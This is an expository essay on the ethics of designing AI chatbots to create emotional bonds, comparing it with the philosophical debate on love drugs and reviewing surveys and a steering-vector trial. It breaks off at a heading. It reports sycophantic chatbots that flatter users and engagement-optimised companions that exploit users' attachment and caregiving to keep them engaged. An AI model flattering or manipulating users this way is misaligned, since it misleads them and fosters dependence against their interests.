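# The Ethics of Designing AI Products to Create Emotional Bonds with Users

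## What emotional bonds with AI products are and how design forms them

An emotional bond with an AI product is an attachment that a person forms to conversational software, usually a chatbot. People with such a bond confide in the software, go to it when they are upset, and in some cases grieve when an update changes it. The companies that make these products have a good deal of control over how often such bonds form, since they choose how the software talks, what it remembers about a user and whether it appears to have feelings. Ethicists have only recently begun to ask whether companies may use that control to make people attached. In neuroethics, the study of the ethics of intervening in the brain, philosophers have argued since 2008 about a related subject, love drugs, which strengthen lust, attraction or attachment between people.

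### The four markers of attachment

Attachment is a lasting disposition to seek closeness to a particular figure, turn to it for comfort and feel distress at losing it. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and the adults who look after them, and Mary Ainsworth and other psychologists later extended it to adult life. According to the theory, stress activates an inborn system that drives people towards whoever they regard as protective. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people's ties to chatbots can show all four markers psychologists use to recognise attachment.

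The most visible sign of an emotional bond is seeking closeness, which psychologists call proximity maintenance. Researchers interviewed 14 users of Replika, an app that gives each user one artificial friend or partner, and found that they talked with it every day, for anywhere from minutes to hours. Some kept the app open while they worked.

Separation distress is the sadness or longing a person feels when contact with an attachment figure ends. When Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder and more often described the companion's whole persona as lost.

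A safe haven is a figure a person turns to for relief when distressed. In a small example from NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

A secure base makes a person feel secure enough to go and do other things. A teenager who rehearses an awkward conversation with a chatbot before having it with a friend may be using the chatbot this way. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interactions. But practice alone is weak evidence that a chatbot makes someone feel secure, since people also rehearse in front of mirrors, and De Freitas himself considers this marker the least well supported.

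His evidence for the four markers comes largely from different groups of people using different products. It shows that each marker can occur with a chatbot, but his review doesn't establish how many users show all four at once.

### What attachment is not

Liking a product is different from being attached to it. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that people sometimes keep wanting something even as they like it less. De Freitas and colleagues made a similar distinction when they asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their AI companion as at losing a favourite app, brand or car, but they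 expected to mourn the companion more than any of these. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a beloved pet.

Using an AI product does not prove attachment to it either. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". When asked to name the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT.

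Much of this use is probably habit, a routine that a time or place triggers. Someone who opens a chatbot every lunchtime out of habit would be content with a different one tomorrow. In a poll, one American user said they would swap their current tool "for a better one with zero emotional response". But an attached user doesn't see the chatbot as replaceable, which is why updates can hurt.

Psychologists call bonds with celebrities parasocial. These bonds can involve real attachment, but they run one way, because the celebrity does not know the fan and never answers. Kirk and colleagues also apply the term to AI, where it fits imperfectly because a chatbot answers each message and tailors the answer to the person who wrote it, whether or not anything in the software cares about that person.

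A person is emotionally dependent when they keep relying on someone or something for emotional support even though doing so no longer serves them well. Attachment can turn into dependence, but it does not have to. Most attachments between people are good for them, so an argument against making users dependent does not by itself show that it is wrong to let them become attached.

### Companions and general assistants

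An AI companion is a conversational AI product built for an ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationship with its user. Examples include Replika, Character.AI (28 million active users by De Freitas's figures), Chai (4 million) and the Chinese XiaoIce (more than 660 million users). General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are designed to help with whatever task the user brings, but people use them for company too. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts as a companion any AI that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. This definition suits a study of harms, which can arise from either sort of product. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of responsibility, because it distinguishes a company that set out to sell a relationship from one whose customers formed a relationship with a product made for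 another purpose.

Most of the companionship people get from AI comes from general-purpose assistants. In a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose AI accounted for 68% of this use and purpose-built companions for 5%.

Bonds with AI companions appear to be stronger than bonds with general assistants. In De Freitas's work, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Part of that gap must come from who signs up, since a person who downloads Replika is already looking for a relationship. A comparison of existing users cannot separate the effect of the design from what those users already wanted.

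### How many people use AI this way

Estimates for adults vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. The narrowest recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Such use is more common among younger adults, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

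*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure than Pew's, classing 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May 2026. This broad label covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for entertainment, personal advice, talking about feelings or several other purposes. Of this group, 66% had used one for entertainment and only 20% had turned to one when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

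Among companion users in the Elon survey, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. If missing it a lot is a rough sign of attachment, then about 6% of US adult internet users, or millions of people, are attached.

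Estimates for teenagers vary even more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. Earlier in 2025, the US advocacy group Common Sense Media had asked about AI companions in particular, and reported in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* that 72% had tried one at least once and 13% used one daily. In October 2026, NPR covered a survey of 5,500 US students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two thirds used AI both for schoolwork and for company or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. These numbers can't be read as growth over time, because the surveys covered different ages and asked different questions. The JED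 figure, for example, could include a student who once asked a chatbot how to cope with an overloaded week.

The best evidence from outside the United States is a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% used AI as a companion, and that in most countries users more often rated the quality of that companionship as middling than as high or low. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use led to loneliness, or something else caused both.

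### The features that can foster a bond

Six features recur in the research as likely causes of attachment. Psychologists have a proposed mechanism for each, with evidence of uneven strength.

- Constant availability lets a distressed person get a reply at any hour, and people attach most readily to figures who reliably respond.
- Validation, meaning that the chatbot affirms what users feel and does not criticise them, makes it safe to confide and leaves them feeling heard.
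- Memory of earlier conversations gives the exchange something like a shared past, and lets the replies fit this user and nobody else.
- A named persona with a steady character gives the user one particular figure to become attached to, where a nameless tool offers only a service.
- Self-disclosure, in which the chatbot produces confidences about "itself", invites confidences in return, and trading them is one of the ways people grow close.
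- Simulated feeling leads users to credit the chatbot with an inner life, so that its attention seems to mean something and its sadness seems to call for help.

Users create some of a chatbot's humanlike character themselves. In the Elon survey, 19% had given their chatbot a name and 16% had customised its personality. Validation was the feature they noticed most, with 55% agreeing that AI validated their feelings and 35% finding that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

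An AI invites a bond through self-disclosure, simulated feeling and signs of personal interest in the user, which Kirk and colleagues together call relationship-seeking behaviour. Memory and availability also make an assistant more useful for ordinary work, because it can remember a user's projects and answer at midnight. It is much harder to name a task, outside fiction and role-play, that goes better because the assistant claims to have missed the user. This difference matters for any proposal to restrict relationship-seeking behaviour. The six features may not all work as proposed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for instance, access to earlier chats did not make the AI more likeable.

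### How AI companions compare with other objects of attachment

People become attached to many things besides other people, and De Freitas compares AI companions with four of them. A tick in the table means he considers the feature strongly characteristic of the class. An empty cell means anything weaker, from partly present to absent.

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
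|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal (responds to the person) | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Empathetic (appears to understand emotions) | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available on demand | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Sentient (people perceive an inner life) | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Validating | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Non-judgmental | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Elicits caregiving | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Only AI companions have a tick in every row, and De Freitas concludes that they are "hyper attachment" objects, able to draw out unusually strong attachment behaviour. Friends and relatives are sometimes asleep, busy or critical. Pets are none of these for long, but they cannot talk about a person's problems. The quality in the last row can also be used to exploit users. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. In caregiving capture, a product that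 seems to need its user can exploit that worry to keep him using it.

The table is more an argument than a measurement, because De Freitas chose features he expects to intensify attachment and assigned the ticks by judgement. The AI column would have gaps if the list included touch, keeping promises that require sacrifice, or benefiting from the other person's care. The rows for empathy and sentience concern only the appearance of those traits. Availability depends on the company, which can alter the companion or shut it down, as Replika's users discovered. Still, the comparison helps explain the otherwise odd finding that users expected to mourn an app almost as they would a pet.

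### Bonding as purpose, as means and as side effect

Companies come to make products that people bond with in different ways, and much of the ethical argument depends on which way it was.

Sometimes an emotional bond is an AI product's stated purpose. People who download Replika want an artificial friend or partner, which is what the company offers, so their attachment is a sign that the product works.

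In other products, the bond is a means to longer use or higher sales. De Freitas notes that companion apps for consumers typically earn money from engagement, which gives their makers a reason to add anything that makes leaving harder. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce as a system that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. If a feature kept users talking but made the relationship worse for them, a company with this motive would have a commercial reason to keep it, whereas a company that cared only about the stated purpose would have a reason to drop it. Many firms have both motives, and whether they would keep such a feature is a fair test of which one guides their decisions.

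A bond can also arise as a side effect of training. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's approval of single replies or short exchanges. If people slightly prefer an answer with a joke, a compliment or a question about their day over an equally useful one without it, training shifts the model towards such answers. After enough rounds, its replies encourage a bond that nobody at the company intended. Kirk and colleagues suspect that something like this is happening. They scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. The rise fits their hypothesis, but companies could also have caused it by making their assistants warmer on purpose.

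A company can no longer excuse an emotional bond as incidental once its staff have measured users' attachment, seen that attached users stay longer, and left the design unchanged for that reason. At that point, the company is using the bond to retain users.

Designers and regulators of these products face three questions. The first is when designing for attachment counts as manipulation, meaning influence that uses neither force nor rational persuasion and wrongs people by how it affects their choices. The second is whether users' consent can make such design permissible, since the attachment may change what they want after they have agreed. The third is which features, if any, companies should limit or leave out.

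## The debate about drugs that strengthen love

Years before apps like Replika existed, philosophers were debating whether it is ethical for people to deliberately strengthen their attachments. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu and his colleague Anders Sandberg opened the debate with *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage* (2008), which argued that couples should be free to use drugs to keep their love from fading. Brian Earp, a bioethicist, later joined them, and in 2020 he and Savulescu published a book-length defence. They mostly have in mind a drug that two people agree to take, alongside counselling, to revive a relationship they already have.

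### The argument for love drugs

Savulescu and Sandberg begin their argument with the anthropologist Helen Fisher's account of love, which describes three brain systems that humans share with other mammals. Lust drives a person to look for sex with any suitable partner, attraction narrows their interest to one partner, and attachment keeps a couple together, originally for long enough to raise children. Each system has its own chemistry. People who take testosterone, for example, report more sexual desire but no more attachment to their partners. Attachment seems to depend more on the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. If these chemicals help regulate how people feel about each other, a drug that alters the chemicals should alter the feelings too.

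In *Love Drugs* (2020), Earp and Savulescu say that love has a psychosocial side as well as a chemical one, which includes people's beliefs about their partners and the expectations they absorb from their culture. For example, Oedipus's desire for Jocasta would be very unlikely to survive the news that she was his mother, regardless of his hormone levels.

Savulescu and Sandberg also offer an evolutionary explanation of why love so often fades. They assume that early humans married in their teens and had a life expectancy of around 30, so death would have ended at least half of marriages within 15 years. Genes for longer-lasting attachment would rarely have made a difference. They find the 15 years "surprisingly close" to the median of about 11 years for British marriages that end in divorce.

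This is the weakest part of their case. The 11-year figure covers only marriages that failed, and at the divorce rates they cite, about three in five do not fail. If the 30-year figure is life expectancy at birth, as such figures usually are, it includes people who died as infants, so most people who lived to marry would have lived past 30. A critic in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, also pointed out that, according to the 2008 paper, divorce is most common among younger couples. That would be unexpected if people were outliving their capacity to love. But the ethical argument does not depend on the evolutionary story, because a couple whose love has faded has the same reason to want it back whatever made it fade.

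Stella and Mario, the couple in the book, have children and are thinking about divorce. Earp and Savulescu call their relationship "gray". There is no violence or abuse, they still care about each other, and they have tried many times to revive the romance and failed. Both wish they still felt drawn to each other. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a higher-order desire. On an account of autonomy that goes back to Harry Frankfurt, people are autonomous when they act on desires they want to have. On that account, a drug that restored the couple's attraction would make them more autonomous, since they would again feel what they want to feel.

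The remaining premise is that adults may choose the means to their own flourishing. Savulescu and Sandberg call the version for couples "marital autonomy", the freedom of two people to shape their relationship as they wish. Couples already use wine, massages and marriage counselling to do this. Savulescu and Sandberg see no morally relevant difference between these and a pill, because all of them make the brain more likely to release substances such as oxytocin. The philosopher Peter Herissone-Kelly thinks this is not quite right. He points out in *Controlling Love* that a spray containing oxytocin always delivers it, while a massage may or may not lead to its release, so the spray gives its user more control.

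Using a drug to start a new love is harder to defend, and Savulescu and Sandberg mostly avoid recommending it. Their 2008 paper does include one sympathetic case. Jack and Gill have a child from an accidental pregnancy and plan to stay together for the child's sake, but Jack's depression stops love from developing. Savulescu and Sandberg think he may take Prozac to let love develop, just as a man in a loving marriage may take it to stop depression from ruining the marriage. Few people would object, but the case proves little about love drugs in general, because Prozac only treats the depression and Gill still has to win Jack over.

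### The conditions for using them

Earp and Savulescu also defend some uses of anti-love drugs. Their main example is Bonnie, whose partner Bob beats her. She wants to leave him but stays because she still loves him. Her feelings frustrate her higher-order desire as Stella's do, except that Bonnie needs a bond to weaken. Lopez-Cantero (2020), in *Love by (Someone Else's) Choice*, quotes the three conditions that the book sets for prescribing a drug in cases like hers. In outline, they are:

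- The feelings are clearly undesirable, both objectively and from the point of view of the person who has them.
- The person wants the drug, reasonably believes it will help them achieve a rational higher-order goal, and takes it voluntarily and with informed consent.
- The person cannot overcome the feelings without the drug, or could do so only at a psychological or other cost that they reasonably judge unacceptable.

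Lopez-Cantero argues that these conditions extend easily to love drugs. For Stella and Mario, the undesirable thing is the absence of a feeling. They would have to choose the drug freely, knowing its risks, as a means to the marriage they want. They would also need good reason to think that counselling and effort alone would fail or be too great a burden.

She questions the word "objectively", though, because Earp and Savulescu hold that flourishing differs from person to person and that people must generally judge their own. That leaves no obvious standard for calling someone's feelings objectively undesirable, so she takes the condition to concern only how the feelings seem to the person who has them. This reading makes the book's position more consistent, but it also removes a safeguard for people who have come to accept a bond that harms them.

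Savulescu and Sandberg kept that safeguard in their 2008 paper. They imagine a man who beats his wife, and a couple who both agree to take love drugs and so remain in an abusive marriage. They also imagine Joan, who takes a drug so that she can tolerate the promiscuity of her husband, Peter. They would call this marriage good if both partners endorse and enjoy it, and if Joan can still develop her talents and keep close friendships. They would call it bad if Peter cuts her off from friends and the drug merely keeps her in what amounts to a prison. So a couple can misuse a love drug even when both partners consent, because the relationship also has to be good for them.

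Earp and Savulescu write that giving anyone a love drug or an anti-love drug without their informed consent should be a crime, just as spiking someone's drink is. They allow no exceptions. Yet elsewhere in the book they concede that there "might be an argument" for intervening against the will of a victim of serious, persistent abuse who insists that everything is fine, though they warn about paternalism and suggest treating the abuser instead. It is hard to see how they could use a drug to intervene in such a case without breaking their own rule.

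A spouse may also agree to take the drug because of pressure within the relationship. Savulescu and Sandberg recognised that one spouse may want a deeper attachment while the other would rather let the relationship fade, and that the ties between them make it harder to refuse. They would leave such conflicts to professional counsellors, who already face them when one spouse pressures the other into therapy. Lopez-Cantero doubts that this is enough, because love itself changes what people choose.

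### The duty they later dropped

Immanuel Kant thought a duty to love was absurd, since nobody can love at will. Savulescu and Sandberg answered that people can at least increase the chance of love, as they do by dimming the lights, and so might have a duty to try. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2012) applied this idea to parents in *Natural Selection, Childrearing, and the Ethics of Marriage (and Divorce)*. They argued that parents ought to protect their children from harm, other things being equal, and that the breakdown of a marriage harms children, so parents ought to try to preserve their relationship. If a safe and affordable drug, together with counselling, were the only way to preserve it, they could have a duty to take the drug.

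They qualified this claim heavily, saying that the duty was a moral one that nobody should enforce, that it did not apply to violent marriages, and that a suffering parent might sometimes be justified in leaving even if the child was worse off.

The debate depends heavily on whether divorce itself harms children or whether the harm comes from the troubles that lead to it. Earp and colleagues cite a study by Forehand and colleagues, who found that adolescents with unhappily married parents did about as well as those with happily married parents, and better than those whose parents had divorced. They admit that one study cannot settle the question. The couples who divorced may also have been getting on worse than the unhappy couples who stayed, which could explain the difference between their children.

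By 2020 Earp and Savulescu had given up the claim, and in the book they say only that separation is a different sort of moral decision for people with children. Lopez-Cantero thinks they were right to drop it, because such a duty would have put more pressure on women, whom society already expects to hold families together.

### How good the science is

The most striking evidence comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. To find out whether a vole has bonded, researchers let it choose between its partner and a stranger. Prairie voles normally bond after mating, but when researchers infused oxytocin into the brains of females, or vasopressin into the brains of males, the voles bonded without having mated. The same treatment had no effect on montane voles, a closely related species that does not pair up. In another experiment, researchers introduced the prairie vole's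 gene for the vasopressin receptor, the molecule through which the hormone acts on cells, into the brains of male meadow voles. Male meadow voles normally have many mates, but the treated ones became monogamous.

More recently, however, researchers used gene editing to produce prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor and housed each with a member of the opposite sex for a week. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, the voles still preferred their partners. The missing receptor did affect their behaviour early on. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* found that females without it were less sociable towards unfamiliar males, while males without it were more sociable towards unfamiliar females.

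A love drug could still work if oxytocin strengthens bonds without being necessary for them, and the infusion experiments remain good evidence that it can strengthen bonds in voles. But voles evidently have more than one chemical route to bonding, and extra oxytocin may not do much for a human couple.

In a Swiss experiment that Earp and colleagues cite, couples who had inhaled oxytocin as a nasal spray were less stressed and communicated more positively during an argument. In another experiment, men in relationships who had taken the spray stood further away from an attractive female experimenter, while single men did not. Both results concern behaviour in a laboratory soon after a dose, so they don't show whether a couple will still be close a year later.

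Some findings about oxytocin have not been replicated. A famous 2005 experiment suggested that oxytocin spray made people trust strangers with more money, but when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated it in 2020 with several times as many people, they found no overall effect. The 2005 experiment was about trust rather than love, but it contributed greatly to the excitement about oxytocin. Earp and Savulescu themselves say that researchers would have to fill several gaps in the evidence before anyone used oxytocin as a love drug.

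In the book they put more hope in MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, which some therapists gave to couples into the 1980s, before governments banned it. According to Blair's *A Review of "Love Drugs"*, many people later reported feeling less afraid and more aware of their own and their partner's emotions, which helped them talk honestly, and some simply felt more loving. These reports are encouraging, but they are not enough to separate the drug's effect from the effects of the therapy or the couple's own hopes.

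MDMA may not be a love drug in the ordinary sense. Earp and Savulescu stress that it does not simply bind people together regardless of how well suited they are, and that it helps some couples realise they should part. Because it seems to help people think about a relationship without deciding for them, it is easier to defend morally, but it is also a poor example of a drug that strengthens attachment.

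Their conclusions have become more cautious as their interest has moved from oxytocin to MDMA and psychedelics. Herissone-Kelly observes that they used to say some couples had good reason to take love drugs, and now say mainly that scientists have good reason to study them. They never encouraged couples to experiment at home. In *Should you take ecstasy to improve your marriage*, Earp, Savulescu and Sandberg (2012) answered "not so fast".

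### Feelings of attachment and attachment itself

Herissone-Kelly (2022), in *The Evidence for the Pharmaceutical Strengthening of Attachment*, argues that the oxytocin experiments with couples would not show that a drug had strengthened anyone's attachment, even if every one of them proved repeatable. He understands attachment as a settled disposition to think about, feel about and behave towards someone in certain ways. People remain attached to their partners while asleep or absorbed in a difficult logic proof, even though they feel nothing for them at that moment. To strengthen attachment, a drug would have to make this disposition last longer and survive more trouble. A spray that makes a man feel especially fond of his partner for an afternoon may not do this. Herissone-Kelly says that such experiments show an effect only on "the trappings of attachment".

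Herissone-Kelly makes a related point about brain scans. Regions rich in receptors for oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine are more active when people look at photographs of their romantic partners than when they look at photographs of platonic acquaintances. He finds it more natural to suppose that the photograph triggers this activity because the person is already attached than to take the activity as a sign that the chemicals produce attachment.

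This criticism is fair for experiments that last an afternoon, but it doesn't show that drugs cannot strengthen attachment. Herissone-Kelly accepts that the voles' bonds are real attachments and allows that better studies of humans may be possible. A study could, for instance, give some couples oxytocin and others a placebo during counselling, then follow them for several years. Many moments of warmth could also plausibly add up to a lasting disposition. Savulescu and Sandberg suggest something like this when they propose giving a drug while partners are in close contact, so that the brain learns to associate the partner with the good feeling. The spray and photograph experiments did not test that idea.

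The objection does expose a weakness in how Earp and Savulescu use the word "love". In *Is there such a thing as a love drug*, they decline to choose among definitions of it, because they care less about whether a feeling deserves the name than about whether it does harm and whether a drug could ethically help. That is reasonable for deciding whether someone may take a drug, but to find out whether the drug works, researchers have to decide what they are measuring.

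### Love as a medical matter

Some critics worry less about individual couples than about how people would see love if doctors began to treat it. The sociologist John Evans wrote that "we can all fear the medicalization of love", meaning that people would come to understand and manage love in medical terms. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2015) take this fear seriously in *The Medicalization of Love*. Psychiatrists classed same-sex attraction as an illness as recently as the 1970s, and drug companies might well invent new disorders for people whose relationships are merely unusual.

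A pill can also distract from what is wrong. Earp and colleagues retell a story about a woman whose psychiatrist asked how her antidepressants were working. She said that she felt much better, and that she was still married to the same alcoholic but could now tolerate him.

They reply that medicalisation can do good as well as harm. Few people regret that doctors now treat epilepsy, which was once considered a spiritual condition. Marriage counselling already brings professional expertise into love, and most people accept it. To test whether a drug would make it less acceptable, they describe John and Lisa, who are working on their communication with a counsellor. The counsellor explains the risks and benefits of oxytocin spray, screens them both for likely bad reactions, and gives them the spray at regular intervals with their consent. Nothing in this scene seems frightening, although they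 assume that the spray works.

Earp and colleagues also want doctors to decide whom to treat by asking what would improve people's lives, without first diagnosing a disease. Nobody would then need to call Stella and Mario ill. But the need for a diagnosis limits whom drug companies can sell to, and without it almost any couple could become a customer. Earp and colleagues look to public scepticism, patients' groups and restrictions on the companies to prevent abuses. Sven Nyholm makes a different objection, that a medical approach misrepresents the kind of value love has.

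The philosopher Michael Hauskeller argues that if love drugs worked really well, other people could use them to control someone from the inside. If the drugs gave only a gentle push, there would be little point in developing them, since wine and counselling already do that. In a 2016 response to their critics, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu place MDMA-assisted counselling between eating chocolate and mind control. They add that people could also misuse deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and that the sensible response to such risks is strict rules rather than a ban. They also say that common medicines such as antidepressants and the contraceptive pill are probably already affecting people's relationships, largely unnoticed.

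Herissone-Kelly objects that they never say how much control would be too much. He thinks the kind of control matters more than the amount, and he finds a hint of this in their own work. Their complaint about a potion that made two people fall for each other out of nowhere is that the attraction would have no basis in how well the two suited each other, not that the potion would be too powerful.

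## Evidence that design choices produce attachment

The experiments with oxytocin spray measured what people did soon after a dose, whereas chatbot researchers have followed people for weeks. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembled a drug trial, giving people chatbots with different levels of relationship-seeking behaviour and measuring whether attachment changed with the level.

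### How the dose worked

To vary how warm and relationship-seeking the model was, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added in adjustable amounts to a model's internal activations, the values it computes as it processes text. They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm, relationship-seeking reply with a cool, impersonal reply to the same message. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, makes warm replies more likely, while subtracting it makes cool ones more likely.

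A multiplier sets how much of the vector to add. The trial used five strengths: -1, -0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0 the model behaves normally. At positive strengths it becomes more relationship-seeking, making jokes and claiming experiences it has never had. Negative strengths make it formal and distant.

Written instructions to be friendly or reserved would have been easier to use, but users can undo them by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while models they had steered slightly harder than in the trial barely shifted. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that higher multipliers made the chatbot seem steadily warmer without making its replies less coherent.

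In the main trial, the 2,028 UK adults from Kirk and colleagues' survey of AI companionship talked with one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a chatbot strength, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

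### What changed over four weeks

The table gives the average difference between the two relationship-seeking versions and the two relationship-avoiding ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
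| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the design must have caused these differences. The differences are modest, though, and they are between a warm chatbot and a deliberately cold one. Switching from an ordinary assistant to a slightly warmer one would probably have a smaller effect. Kirk and colleagues also measure separation distress, one of the four markers of attachment, with a single question about sadness.

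Over the month, participants tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet separation distress rose by about two points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations.

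Fading excitement and growing attachment are also normal in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues see a difference because their participants felt less understood as the weeks went on, and this decline was steeper with the warm versions.

People do not always report their feelings accurately, so the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. The test is weaker evidence about design, because the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. People also said goodbye to the coldest version unusually often, though some of them may have done so out of politeness.

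As warmth increased, attachment and appeal both peaked at +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people are put off by software that is effusive or claims to have had a childhood. Commercial models are not far from this peak. Among the 100 models whose rising scores Kirk and colleagues reported, the median 2025 model matched a strength of about +0.28. The match is rough because another model did the scoring from single replies, but it suggests that companies could increase attachment by making their assistants only a little warmer.

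Memory did not make the AI more likeable or improve participants' wellbeing, although they could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Memory may have had little effect partly because warm versions without it also gave people the impression of remembering them. A chatbot that remembered years of someone's life might have a larger effect than one that remembered a month of short chats.

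The topic mattered more than memory did. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, about three times the effect of warmth on reliance. Companies also influence the topic, for example when a chatbot asks how the user's day went.

### Warmth or flattery

The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy, or its tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, as well as its warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a steering strength of -1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of strengths, but its warm chatbots were probably more sycophantic too, so it cannot show how much of the attachment came from warmth and how much from sycophancy.

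Flattery on its own makes people want to use a chatbot again. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who got the flattering one became more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a companion experiment, 804 people read replies to made-up dilemmas, and flattery had its effects whether the AI sounded human or machine-like.

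"Dependence" in the paper's title means a stated willingness to return after one session, which is much weaker than emotional dependence. But the result matters for design because a company could stop a chatbot from ever claiming to have feelings and still draw users back by having it tell them they are right.

### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant changed over the month. They counted separation distress as a sign of wanting the AI, and ratings of how likeable and engaging it was as a sign of liking it. Of all participants, 45% came to want and like it more, 18% came to want and like it less, and 14% came to like it more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

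The 23% figure covers participants in every version, including the cold ones. It depends only on whether each person's ratings trended up or down, so a slight drift could put someone in the group, and some people would land there by chance. Others were sad in the last week because something they had done every day was ending. The profile is not a clinical diagnosis, and the trial provides no evidence that nearly a quarter of users are addicted.

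It is more informative to ask whether warm chatbots made the profile more common, which Kirk and colleagues express as a number needed to harm. This is the number of people who would have to use the warm version, instead of the cold one, for one extra person to develop the profile:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the warm version − risk with the cold version)

The estimate was one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or roughly 4.3 per 100. For instance, if 21 in 100 users of a cold chatbot showed the profile, about 25 in 100 users of a warm one would.

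They then compared people who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot, which is closest to how people use companions, with people who discussed policy with a cold one. This time there was one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9 per 100. This result is statistically firmer than the first, which was one for every 23. The researchers tested only for an increase in risk, and the first result would have been borderline significant if they had tested for a change in either direction.

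If the result held outside the trial, there would be about 43,000 extra cases in every million users. Whether that is a serious harm depends on what happens to those people afterwards, which nobody has tracked.

Repeated use also seems to change what people want from AI later. A month with a warm chatbot made participants more inclined to seek AI companionship, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another 28-day trial, in which researchers told some participants to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT every day. Before and after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they would take a personal problem to an AI, a person or both. Emotional support from ChatGPT was better only for people who had chosen it, but it shifted preferences towards AI even among people who had not chosen it.

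### Trials that found less

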